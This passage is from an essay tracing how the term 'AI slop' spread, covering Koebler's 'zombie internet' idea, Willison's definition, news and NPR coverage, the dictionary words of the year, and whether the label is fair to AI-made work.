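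These examples extend Koebler's idea of the zombie internet. The passage Willison quotes from the new essay adds people who use AI to write to other people, some of whom are using it too. Nobody in the Orioles example was a spammer or made money from the mistake, so payment for engagement explains Shrimp Jesus much better than it explains a baseball fan pasting in a chatbot's answer.

Koebler cited a Pew poll in which most people said being able to tell AI work from human work was important, but most doubted they could. He also cited research showing that readers rate writing lower when they believe AI wrote it. These findings make his frustration understandable, but neither measures how tiring the checking is, so that part of the essay rests on his own experience and his friends' stories.

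His method of spotting AI writing is also unreliable. Elezea's *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain* (2026), a blog post named after the essay, quotes a later passage in which Koebler noticed he had written a sentence of the form "it's not just x, it's y", which many people regard as a sign of AI. He deleted it and wondered whether he had always written that way.

He had done it before. In the brute force essay 14 months earlier, he wrote, "It is not just that people making AI slop are spamming the internet," and then said what else it was. ChatGPT had been around for more than two years by then, so we can't tell from this whether he picked up the habit from a machine, but it does show that a single phrase proves little. He had stronger grounds for suspecting the tax podcast, whose host, he told the Los Angeles audience, had used such phrases about 14 times in a row.

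Koebler also said at the same event that the surreal clips of earlier years had not tricked him at all, but that real video had become much harder to tell from fake in the previous few months. Another panellist had believed a video of a talented dancer was real until the same routine kept appearing in other clips.

Koebler had also brought copies of his essay as a zine, a small home-made magazine he had put together in his garage two days earlier. He admitted it was "not the best zine", but thought that was the point.

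## Did the interviews spread the term "AI slop"?

Koebler did not coin "AI slop", and his best-documented early interviews did nothing to spread the term, because he used other words. He talked about "AI spam" and "junk" on The Big Story in May 2024, and used similar words on Tech Won't Save Us that July. Neither transcript contains the word "slop". By the time it appeared in the titles of his interviews, programmers and newspapers had been using it for months.

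### From pig feed to search results

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). People seem to have started applying it to AI material after image generators came out in 2022. A New York Times article, reprinted as The Star's *First came ‘spam’. Now, with AI, we’ve got ‘slop’* (2024), traced this use to YouTube comments and the message boards 4chan and Hacker News. Nobody seems to know who first used it this way.

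The word had reached a national magazine by January 2024. *Word* (O'Toole, 2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes a Rolling Stone article of 27 January by Robert Evans that described "synthetic information" as "the fancy term for AI-generated slop". Evans didn't explain "slop", so he presumably expected readers to understand it. His article appeared before Shrimp Jesus became a joke outside Facebook in March.

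The word became popular in May, when people used it about Google rather than Facebook. One Man and His Blog's *An unstoppable tide of server-generated slop* (2024) quotes an X user who complained that every search now began with "a wall of LLM slop". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that writes text.) On 6 May another user, @deepfates, predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary as the name for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

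Simon Willison, a programmer who had been linking to Koebler's articles since 2023, took up the idea two days later. Willison's *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024) applied the word to material that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", such as a Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the city's sights. *‘Slop’ as a Neologism for Mindlessly Spewed AI-Generated Content* (2024), a post on the popular technology blog Daring Fireball, repeated his definition the same day with the one-word comment "Endorsed."

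Later that month Google put AI-written answers at the top of its American search results. One answer suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. The New York Times article links the growing use of "slop" to this launch, although it also counts strange Facebook posts as slop.

The Guardian explained the word "slop" to its readers on 19 May, in an article titled *Slop is the new spam* in print (Hern and Milmo, 2024). The online headline, which Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, used both "slop" and "zombie internet", the name Koebler had proposed that month. Koebler's interview with The Big Story came out five days after the article.

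Willison has never claimed to have invented the term. He told the New York Times that he might have been "quite late to the party". In the same article, the linguist Adam Aleksic said the word showed promise but had not yet reached a broader audience.

"Slop" lost to "brain rot" for Oxford's 2024 word of the year, as Willison (2025) recalled. In November 2025, the Australian Macquarie Dictionary (2025) chose "AI slop" as its word of the year. The term won both the committee's vote and the public's, according to The New Daily's *Macquarie’s word of the year is a load of slop* (2025). Merriam-Webster chose "slop" in December, and the American Dialect Society also chose it as its word of the year for 2025.

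### When Koebler adopted the word

Other people were calling Koebler's subject "slop" before he put the word in a headline. On 15 July 2024, Willison recommended an article with "AI Spam" in its title and wrote that Koebler "has been on the Facebook AI slop beat for a while".

404 Media published *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* the following month. Before the end of August, the podcast Ten Thousand Posts had titled its interview with Koebler "The Big Slop". In September 2025, Factually! titled its episode with him "Will A.I. Slop Replace the Internet?" Producers choose titles they expect people to recognise, so these are at least as much evidence that the word had become familiar as that Koebler helped spread it.

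"Zombie internet" is a better test of Koebler's influence on vocabulary because he promoted it himself. It was in a Guardian headline within days, which shows that a phrase of his could spread quickly through an article, without a podcast. Xataka On's *The Internet Brought Us ‘Spam.’ AI Is Bringing Us 'Slop'* also divides the credit, quoting Willison on "slop" and naming Koebler for "zombie internet". But "zombie internet" never became nearly as common as "slop", even though Koebler explained it on The Big Story and Tech Won't Save Us.

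### NPR's change of vocabulary

As early as May 2024, NPR, the American public radio network, credited 404 Media with tracking a surge in AI-generated Facebook posts. NPR called the posts "spam" throughout its report, not "slop", though it later changed the word it used. It quoted Goldstein, several Facebook users and Brian Penny, a freelance writer who had been following AI images on the site for nearly two years. It did not quote Koebler, although it reported his findings.

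NPR interviewed Koebler in August 2025 for a report with "AI slop" in its headline, though one of the phrases it quoted from him described AI as "superpowering spam".

Koebler did not appear on NPR's other programmes about AI slop that year. The guests on It's Been a Minute's *How AI slop is clogging your brain*, from September, were Drew Harwell of the Washington Post and the freelance writer Emma Marris. In *2025 has seen an explosion of AI-generated slop*, from December, the NPR reporters Bond and Brumfiel (2025) discussed three popular fakes, including a video of rabbits on a trampoline that had about 200 million views on TikTok. Their host, Scott Detrow, introduced the term with "The kids call it AI slop".

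NPR switched from "spam" to "slop" sometime in the 15 months between the first report and the Koebler interview. Koebler may have influenced the change, but NPR's journalists could just as easily have picked up the word from the Guardian, the New York Times or their own social media feeds. Detrow jokingly gave the credit to young people online.

### Who else was spreading it

Ordinary users also spread the term. Théodore Cazals, a 19-year-old French student, ran a popular Twitter account called Insane Facebook AI Slop, which reposted the strangest pictures. Yarm interviewed him about his five favourites in *Devoid of Sense* and described "AI slop" as already widely known, with unknown origins. The account showed people the pictures and the term together, which a podcast could not do.

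Other journalists were using the term too. On 24 August 2024, Radio New Zealand ran *Why internet searches are serving up 'AI slop'*, which featured the writer Danyl McLauchlan. New York magazine also published a long feature that year. An extract on a Social Science Research Council site calls slop "a term of art, akin to spam" and describes a fiction editor who was receiving dozens of versions of the same AI-written story, in which three scientists save the Earth.

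The best evidence for Koebler's influence concerns 404 Media's articles. In the British magazine Prospect, *Is anyone out there?* (September 2024) said the site had "done more than anyone else" to work out what was behind the slop on Facebook. It retold the site's findings about training seminars, hijacked accounts and payments from Meta, but mentioned no interview. Willison summarised the August article for his own readers. These examples make it likely that Koebler shaped what people understood by Facebook slop, but that is different from spreading the term.

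### Why being early and often cited is not enough

Koebler's reporting and the word "slop" could have become popular at the same time without either causing the other. As AI material spread across the internet, editors had more reason to interview someone who could explain it, and people had more need for a short name for it.

Willison's attempt to popularize a second term suggests that promotion alone does not explain the spread of "slop". The day after his post about "slop", he proposed "slom" on the same blog for spam made with AI. The term would have suited many of Koebler's Facebook pages, but it did not catch on. "Slop" had the advantage of already being in use. It was also an ordinary English word that seemed to fit, which is why Aleksic thought it might last. Greg Barlow, Merriam-Webster's president, called it "such an illustrative word" in an interview carried by PBS's *Merriam-Webster's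 word of the year for 2025 is AI's slop* (2025).

Researchers could count the news articles that use "AI slop" and "AI spam" each week, as separate shares of all articles published, and check whether "AI slop" became more common just after Koebler's interviews. They would need to count the full phrases, since a search for "slop" alone would also return articles about pig farms. Search engine data by country might be even more revealing. If a programme's audience was mostly in one country and searches for "AI slop" rose only there, the programme would be a plausible cause.

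Even if use of the term rose just after an interview, it would be hard to tell whether the interview was the cause. Koebler appeared on What A Day in October 2025, the same autumn that OpenAI released Sora 2, and a new app full of AI videos probably did far more to spread the term than one podcast episode. News archives also wouldn't show whether listeners heard the term from Koebler and repeated it to friends. The most convincing evidence would be writers or editors saying they had learned it from him.

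A growth figure alone doesn't show how common a word is or why its use grew. Oxford's word of the year for 2026 is "slopaganda", which Heaton (2026), in *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, defines as low-quality propaganda made with generative AI and widely distributed online. Its use rose by more than 1,300% in a year, according to Inquisitr's *Oxford names 'slopaganda' its 2026 Word of the Year* (2026). That made it at least 14 times as common, but the rise could have been from 10 uses to 140 or from 10,000 to 140,000. Inquisitr attributes the increase to coverage of the American midterm elections.

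By then platforms were also using the term in their own products. In July 2026 LinkedIn added a "Seems Like AI Slop" button for reporting posts, according to an article listed on 404 Media's *AI Slop* page. In its summary there, 404 Media describes the button as "following" its reporting on slop at LinkedIn. The button did come after the reporting, but 404 Media has an interest in claiming a connection, and LinkedIn's users had presumably noticed the problem themselves.

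### Is "slop" a fair word?

Some people who make things with AI object that "slop" condemns their work before anyone has looked at it. Jeanine Wright, chief executive of the podcast company Inception Point AI, said that critics who still call all AI-generated content slop are "probably lazy luddites". Indicator, which investigates online deception, quoted her in an article about her company's shows.

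She has a point about the word "all". People do use "slop" for any AI image, however much care went into it, and the word then describes how someone made the image rather than how good it is. Willison ruled out that use in his original post, where he wrote that "not all AI-generated content is slop" and that he was happy to use language models himself but staked his credibility on whatever he published.

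Indicator's reporter also agreed that some AI content is not slop, but he thought the word suited Inception Point's podcasts. He had listened to 19 episodes and heard startling groans, randomly repeated words, and nonsensical sentences. Even when the audio worked, he found the shows to be little more than basic facts padded with metaphors.

The company was publishing 3,000 episodes a week, which makes his judgement easier to believe. The 19 episodes in the sample lasted 202 minutes in total, or nearly 11 minutes each, so a week's production would come to about 530 hours. Thirteen people working 40 hours a week could not listen to all of it once, let alone correct it. Wright's objection is a good defence of careful work made with AI, but a weak one of a catalogue that hardly anyone could have checked.

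Other cases are harder, partly because the definitions differ. Merriam-Webster's requires low quality and usually large quantity. Macquarie's omits quantity but adds that the user did not request the material and that it often contains errors. Garilao, the Filipino student with the cartoon kitten, spends an hour or two on each clip and has hundreds of thousands of subscribers. Under Macquarie's definition, a clip might not be slop for a subscriber but could be for a stranger who gets it as a YouTube recommendation. Shrimp Jesus is an easier case because Facebook showed it to huge numbers of people who had never followed the pages posting it.

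The dictionaries also reserve the word for AI output, although people can mass-produce careless work without AI. Prospect's article mentions "churnalism", the journalist Nick Davies's name for newsrooms that made junior staff rewrite other people's stories at a rate of one every hour, or even every 45 minutes. A bad article is just as bad when a tired person wrote it, but there is still a reason for a separate word, because no newsroom could have produced 530 hours of audio a week so cheaply.

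Users who press LinkedIn's button have to make these distinctions themselves. They can't see how long the author spent on a post or whether anyone checked it, and they may wrongly think AI was involved, as some of Koebler's friends did.
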